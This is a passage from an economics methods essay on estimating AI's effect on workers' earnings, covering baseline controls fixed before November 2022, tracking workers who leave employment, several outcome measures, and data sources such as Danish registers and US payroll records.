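To estimate the total loss, researchers should fix each person's exposure, occupation, hours, industry and firm at their values before November 2022. Fixing exposure is as important as fixing the controls. Suppose 100 exposed workers earn $30 an hour and 100 less exposed workers earn $20, and AI moves 10 of the exposed workers into the less exposed jobs at $20. If each person keeps their 2022 exposure score, mean pay in the exposed group falls by $1 and the estimate is correct. If the scores change when people change jobs, mean pay is still $30 in one group and $20 in the other, so the estimate misses the loss.

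The baseline date also matters. Autor and colleagues classified workers by their industry in 1991, when their study period began. For the part of their method that used Chinese exports to other rich countries, they used each worker's industry in 1988, in case people had already left industries where they expected competition. Few people could have changed jobs because of ChatGPT before its release, but the pandemic had distorted employment in 2021 and 2022. Someone who joined a software firm during the hiring boom might have lost that job even without AI. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with people's occupations in 2019.

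When AI exposure is scored by occupation, researchers can't control for detailed occupation, because everyone who started in the same one has the same score. They have to compare people from similar occupations instead, by controlling for broad occupational groups or characteristics such as average pay. Studies of AI adoption can control for detailed occupation, because people in the same occupation differ in whether they use AI.

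The choice of comparison group can change the estimate a lot. Edin and colleagues counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s. Swedish workers who started in those occupations lost about 5% of their cumulative earnings relative to workers of the same gender, age, education, income and location in 1985. When the comparison workers also had to have started in similar occupations and industries, the loss was only about 2%. The 5% figure may include the effects of trends unrelated to the decline, while the 2% figure leaves out any loss that similar occupations shared.

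Edin and colleagues also checked characteristics that their main controls did not include. After they applied the first set of controls, workers in declining occupations had similar cognitive skills, parental earnings and earlier pay to workers in other occupations. This makes it less likely that the workers in declining occupations would have done worse even without the decline.

In a study that follows the same people, baseline controls work only if their effects can vary over time. Comparing each person with their own past already removes constant differences in pay, such as graduates always earning more. But graduates' pay may also have grown at a different rate since 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard allow for such differences in growth by measuring age, sex and experience in 2022 and estimating a separate effect of each for every month.

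### Follow people, including those who stop working

Records of current employees leave out many of the people with the largest losses. Manning and colleagues cite research finding that among US workers who lost jobs in the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. In Sweden, unemployment accounted for about a third of the employment lost by people in declining occupations, and retraining accounted for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers also retired slightly earlier.

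Someone who stops working should therefore stay in the group where they started, with earnings of zero. The data must distinguish these people from those who have died or emigrated, whose earnings are missing for other reasons.

Tracking the same workers over time can also reveal losses among those who keep their jobs. In the US payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in average base pay between more and less exposed jobs. But among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed jobs. An overall average can hide this slower growth if exposed jobs take on fewer low-paid newcomers, which raises the average.

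Adding up several years of earnings is better than comparing a single later year with 2022. Suppose someone who earns $50,000 a year spends a year out of work and then finds another job at the same pay. In the fifth year they are earning $50,000 again, but they have lost 20% of their earnings over the five years. Autor and colleagues added up earnings over 16 years and found that workers from an industry at the 75th percentile of import growth lost a total of 46% of one year's initial pay relative to those at the 25th percentile, or about 3% of initial pay a year.

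### Measure several outcomes together

An occupation's pay can rise while its jobs disappear. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US proofreaders fell by 60%, but their hourly pay rose by 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249%, but their pay rose by only 16%. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that these changes depend on which tasks technology takes over. If it takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people do it and they earn more. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and its relative pay falls.

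A study of pay alone would suggest that technology was good for proofreaders, and a study of employment alone would suggest that it was good for taxi drivers. Neither would show what happened to the people who started in those jobs. For each person, a study of AI should record at least:

- earnings, including zeros
- weekly hours, and whether the person wants more or fewer
- occupational rank, meaning the average pay of the person's current occupation as it was before November 2022
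- firm pay level, meaning what the person's current employer paid on average before November 2022
- job security, such as months of unemployment, temporary contracts and departures from the labour force.

New firms and occupations have no pay from before November 2022, so the researcher should report moves into them separately.

Occupational rank matters because much of the reward for skilled work depends on the occupation. In a 2008 survey of 1,295 US workers, people whose duties required more expertise earned more. When Autor and Thompson compared only people in the same occupation, this pay gap shrank by about 60%.

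Job security can worsen even for people who find new work. Goldman Sachs estimated, as reported by Fortune (2026), that recessions raised the risk of becoming unemployed again by about five percentage points more for workers who had lost jobs to technology than for other displaced workers. The technology-displaced workers' risk of leaving the labour force also rose by about five points more. The starting wage in a new job doesn't reflect either risk.

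Measuring more outcomes also increases the risk of a false finding. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect even if AI had none. The researcher should name a main outcome in advance, and cumulative earnings is the natural choice for measuring the total loss.

### Show what each set of controls removes

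A study should report its main estimate without controls, with baseline controls and with current controls. In an earlier example, the exposed group began with 40 analysts instead of 60, and AI moved its 10 lower-paid analysts into clerk jobs. The estimates with no control and with a control for current occupation had opposite signs. Adding a baseline control settles the question:

| Estimate | Effect on mean hourly pay | What changes from the row above |
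|---|---|---|
| No controls | −$3.90 | |
| Control for occupation before AI | −$0.90 | Removes the $3.00 gap that existed before AI |
| Control for current occupation | +$0.88 | Removes the losses from changing occupation and adds a false gain, because the remaining analysts were already better paid |

The true effect is −$0.90. The baseline estimate weights the two occupations by the exposed group's starting mix. An ordinary regression would weight analysts and clerks equally here and give an estimate of −$1.13, so the study should also state how it weights occupations.

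Measuring the sorting effect requires the methods in the previous section, and the difference between the last two rows does not measure it. In real data, even a baseline control can remove part of AI's effect, as the graduate share may do in the US payroll data, so it helps to show the estimate with and without each disputed control.

### Report the spread of gains and losses

Averages can hide large losses for some workers. In Sweden, the average loss from occupational decline was 2% to 5% of earnings, but workers who began in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8% to 11%. Losses from Chinese imports were also larger for people who started on low wages, while high earners changed employers with little loss of earnings. Both results come from grouping people by their initial pay. Grouping them by current pay would classify many of those who lost the most as low-paid, whatever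 they earned at the start.

Another useful measure is the difference between exposed workers and the comparison group in the share whose earnings fell by more than 10%. The share among exposed workers means little on its own because earnings vary so much without AI. Among similar Danish workers, the standard deviation of earnings changes was about 30 percentage points by December 2024. If those changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 37% of workers would have lost more than 10% anyway.

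Under the same assumption, the table compares two ways in which AI could lower average earnings by 2%.

| What AI does | Extra workers who lose more than 10% | Extra workers who lose more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 2% | 2.5 in every 100 | 0.7 in every 100 |
| One worker in 20 loses 40%, and the others lose nothing | 2.4 in every 100 | 1.6 in every 100 |

The 10% threshold barely distinguishes a small loss for everyone from a large loss for a few, so a study should report several thresholds. It should also report the share of workers who gained more than 10%. These are net figures, so if AI pushed 5% of workers below a threshold and lifted another 5% above it, the share below would not change.

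### Controls and safer versions

The table gives a safer version of each common control for a study of the total loss.

| Control | Case for using it | What it can hide | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Pay and employment were already changing at different rates across occupations | Moves into worse or better jobs | Occupation before November 2022, in broad groups if exposure is an occupation score |
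| Hours | Part-time workers earn less per week regardless of AI | Cuts in hours, or longer hours for the same salary | Hours in 2022, with current hours as an outcome |
| Employment | Only people with jobs have a wage | Job loss, long searches for work and early retirement | Everyone who worked in 2022, with zero earnings for those without work |
| Industry | Interest rates and the end of the technology boom affected some industries more | Losses shared by a whole industry | Industry in 2022, with results both with and without separate industry trends |
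| Firm | Firms differ in pay and in how well they are doing | Moves to firms that pay less, and cuts across a whole firm | The 2022 employer's size and average pay, with the current employer's pay level as an outcome |
| Education | The pandemic and other events affected graduates in particular | AI's effects on graduate work, and decisions to study for longer | Qualifications before November 2022, with results both with and without the control |
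| Remote work | Remote work may itself reduce junior hiring | Effects that AI has because remote work had already put tasks into digital form | How suitable the person's 2022 job was for remote work, with results both with and without the control |

### People who had no job before AI

Someone who finished university in 2025 usually has no earlier career to control for. This is a serious gap, because the clearest decline in the US payroll data is in the hiring of people aged 22 to 25. A study of entrants should include everyone who finished education in a given year, whether or not they found work, so it needs a measure of AI exposure that doesn't depend on having a job.

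One option is to score graduates' exposure to AI by field of study, using the average exposure of the jobs that graduates in each field entered before AI. Suppose half of the accounting graduates of 2015 to 2019 entered jobs with an exposure score of 0.8 and the other half entered jobs with a score of 0.2. Every later accounting graduate then gets a score of 0.5, including those who are unemployed or working in a shop.

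Students who completed a four-year degree on time by mid-2026 had enrolled before ChatGPT's release, although some changed subject later. Those who graduate from 2027 onwards may have chosen their course with AI in mind, so field of study will become a less reliable baseline. This baseline also leaves out people who left education without specialising, and it can't separate AI's effects from those of other changes that affected the same subjects, such as the technology slump that computing graduates faced.

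Researchers can also compare graduation cohorts, for example the 2024 and 2017 cohorts two years after graduation. This includes people from every course, but researchers would count every difference between the cohorts as an effect of AI, including the effects of pandemic schooling and higher interest rates. Students may also stay in education when jobs are scarce, so researchers should group them by the year they were due to finish.

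Comparing the change in earnings between cohorts across fields removes some of these problems. Suppose computing graduates' average earnings two years after graduation fell from $60,000 before AI to $54,000 after it, counting those without work as earning zero. Nursing graduates' earnings fell from $50,000 to $49,000. If whatever lowered nursing graduates' earnings by $1,000 lowered computing graduates' earnings by the same amount, the remaining $5,000 is the estimated effect of AI. The estimate is too large if the technology slump caused part of that $5,000, and too small if AI also lowered nursing graduates' earnings.

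A local comparison instead groups people by where they lived before AI, and compares places with more and fewer exposed jobs. It includes people without degrees and people who have never worked. Economists have used this approach to study Chinese imports. *The China shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reports that the effects of those imports were most visible in places with many of the exposed industries. The contrast between places may be smaller for AI. Brookings notes that many highly exposed occupations, such as clerical work, are not especially concentrated in particular local labour markets.

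In US payroll data, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell between November 2022 and June 2026 by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states where people used Anthropic's chatbot most relative to the labour force. But the West has much of the US technology sector, so a local comparison may also confuse the effects of AI with those of the technology slump. Employers can also hire remote staff from elsewhere, which spreads the effect across places.

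For graduates, combining field and cohort probably gives the best main estimate. For people who left education without specialising, the local comparison may be the only option. In both cases, the outcomes should include the time to a first job, the occupational rank of that job and total earnings over the first several years.

### Objections

Baseline controls do not remove shocks that arrived at the same time as AI. Fixing a worker's occupation at its 2022 value does not account for an interest-rate rise that hit that occupation in 2023. Repeating the comparison for earlier periods helps, as with the placebo tests described earlier. Autor and colleagues checked that future growth in imports did not predict past changes in workers' earnings. They also used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate import growth that did not come from changes in the US economy. Using other countries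 in this way is harder for AI, because the main chatbots reached most rich countries at about the same time. Comparing countries whose interest rates followed different paths could partly replace this method.

Occupation codes also contain errors. If a tenth of the workers in each of two equal-sized exposure groups belong in the other group, the measured gap between the groups will be only 80% of the true gap. Errors do more damage to studies that use changes in occupation as an outcome. If a random 5% of codes are wrong each year, almost 10% of the people who stayed in their occupation will appear to have changed it. That is about as many as actually changed occupation in a year in Song and colleagues' US data. Earnings are a safer main outcome because researchers need only each worker's starting occupation, which they can check against several earlier records.

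How researchers fill in missing codes matters too. The US payroll data lack job titles for roughly 30% of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the worker's most recent earlier code or, if there is none, the next one. They report that this barely affects their descriptive findings. But in a study of moves between jobs, the next code can be a bad control. If a displaced analyst's first code dates from 2024 and is for a clerk, the baseline will wrongly record the analyst as a clerk who never changed jobs.

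No comparison between workers measures effects on the whole economy. Edin and colleagues argue that their estimates probably overstate the absolute loss from occupational decline, because technology tends to benefit workers in other occupations. Estimates for AI could instead understate the loss if displaced workers compete for less exposed jobs and lower pay there. A study can at least report the total effect under several assumptions about the comparison group, as in the earlier example of the firm with 1,000 jobs.

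Measuring the change in the comparison group requires an economic model. Humlum and Vestergaard use one to argue that AI had little effect on Danish workers who did not use chatbots. They found no change in adopters' pay or employment, and in their model adopters affect other workers only through such changes. But *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most theoretical work compares the economy before and after a new technology. Such work leaves out the unemployment, skill mismatches and rigid wages during the adjustment, which records of individual workers can capture.

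### Which data allow this now

No single source has everything that the procedure requires, but Danish data come closest:

| Source | Follows people who change employer | Earnings | Hours | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish government registers | Yes | Monthly | Yes | Yes |
| US payroll records from ADP | Only at firms that use ADP | Base pay | Full-time or part-time status | Missing for about 30%, partly filled in |
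| US Social Security records | Yes | Yearly | No | No, but they show the employer's industry |
| US Current Population Survey | For up to 16 months | Reported by respondents | Yes | Yes |

Danish registers cover every job in the country each month from 2008 onwards. The government can also send surveys to every resident's digital mailbox, and Humlum and Vestergaard used this system to find out who used chatbots. A little over a fifth of the 115,000 workers they invited in late 2024 gave complete answers. The survey did not record when workers began using chatbots, so researchers can't compare their pay just before and after they started. Swedish records allow similar studies of exposure, and Edin and colleagues could also check workers' cognitive skills.

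US payroll records are timely and large, but they exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips, which make up a larger share of pay in well-paid jobs that are highly exposed to AI. The firms are anonymous, so researchers can't add information about which ones adopted AI. A worker who moves to a firm outside the sample looks the same as one who stops working. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks trends in these records. Anyone can download its results by occupation, but not the individual records needed to follow people.

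Social Security records can follow Americans for decades and across employers, and they include years without earnings. They do not record hours or spells of unemployment within a year. They also do not record occupation, so researchers must get it from another source, such as a linked survey.

The Current Population Survey records hours, occupation and unemployment, but its samples are too small for reliable estimates of narrow age groups within occupations. It also follows addresses rather than people, so it loses anyone who moves, perhaps to look for work. The larger American Community Survey interviews different people each year. The US Census Bureau has changed that survey's population weights, and advises users to compare percentages, averages and rates instead of totals where possible.

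Brookings warns that early research on AI may concentrate on whatever the available data cover. In the United States, those data favour people who already have jobs, and payroll data are also biased towards large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal source as frequent individual records of all employment, with each worker's age and occupation. To measure distributional harms, it would also need to include hours, pay beyond base salary and links to people's records when they are out of work.

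US employers already report each worker's earnings for tax purposes, so adding occupation and hours to those reports would supply much of the missing data. It would be cheaper for household surveys to ask people what job they held, or what they were studying, in October 2022. That would give a baseline to many surveys that now record only current occupation, although people's memories of 2022 will become less reliable each year.
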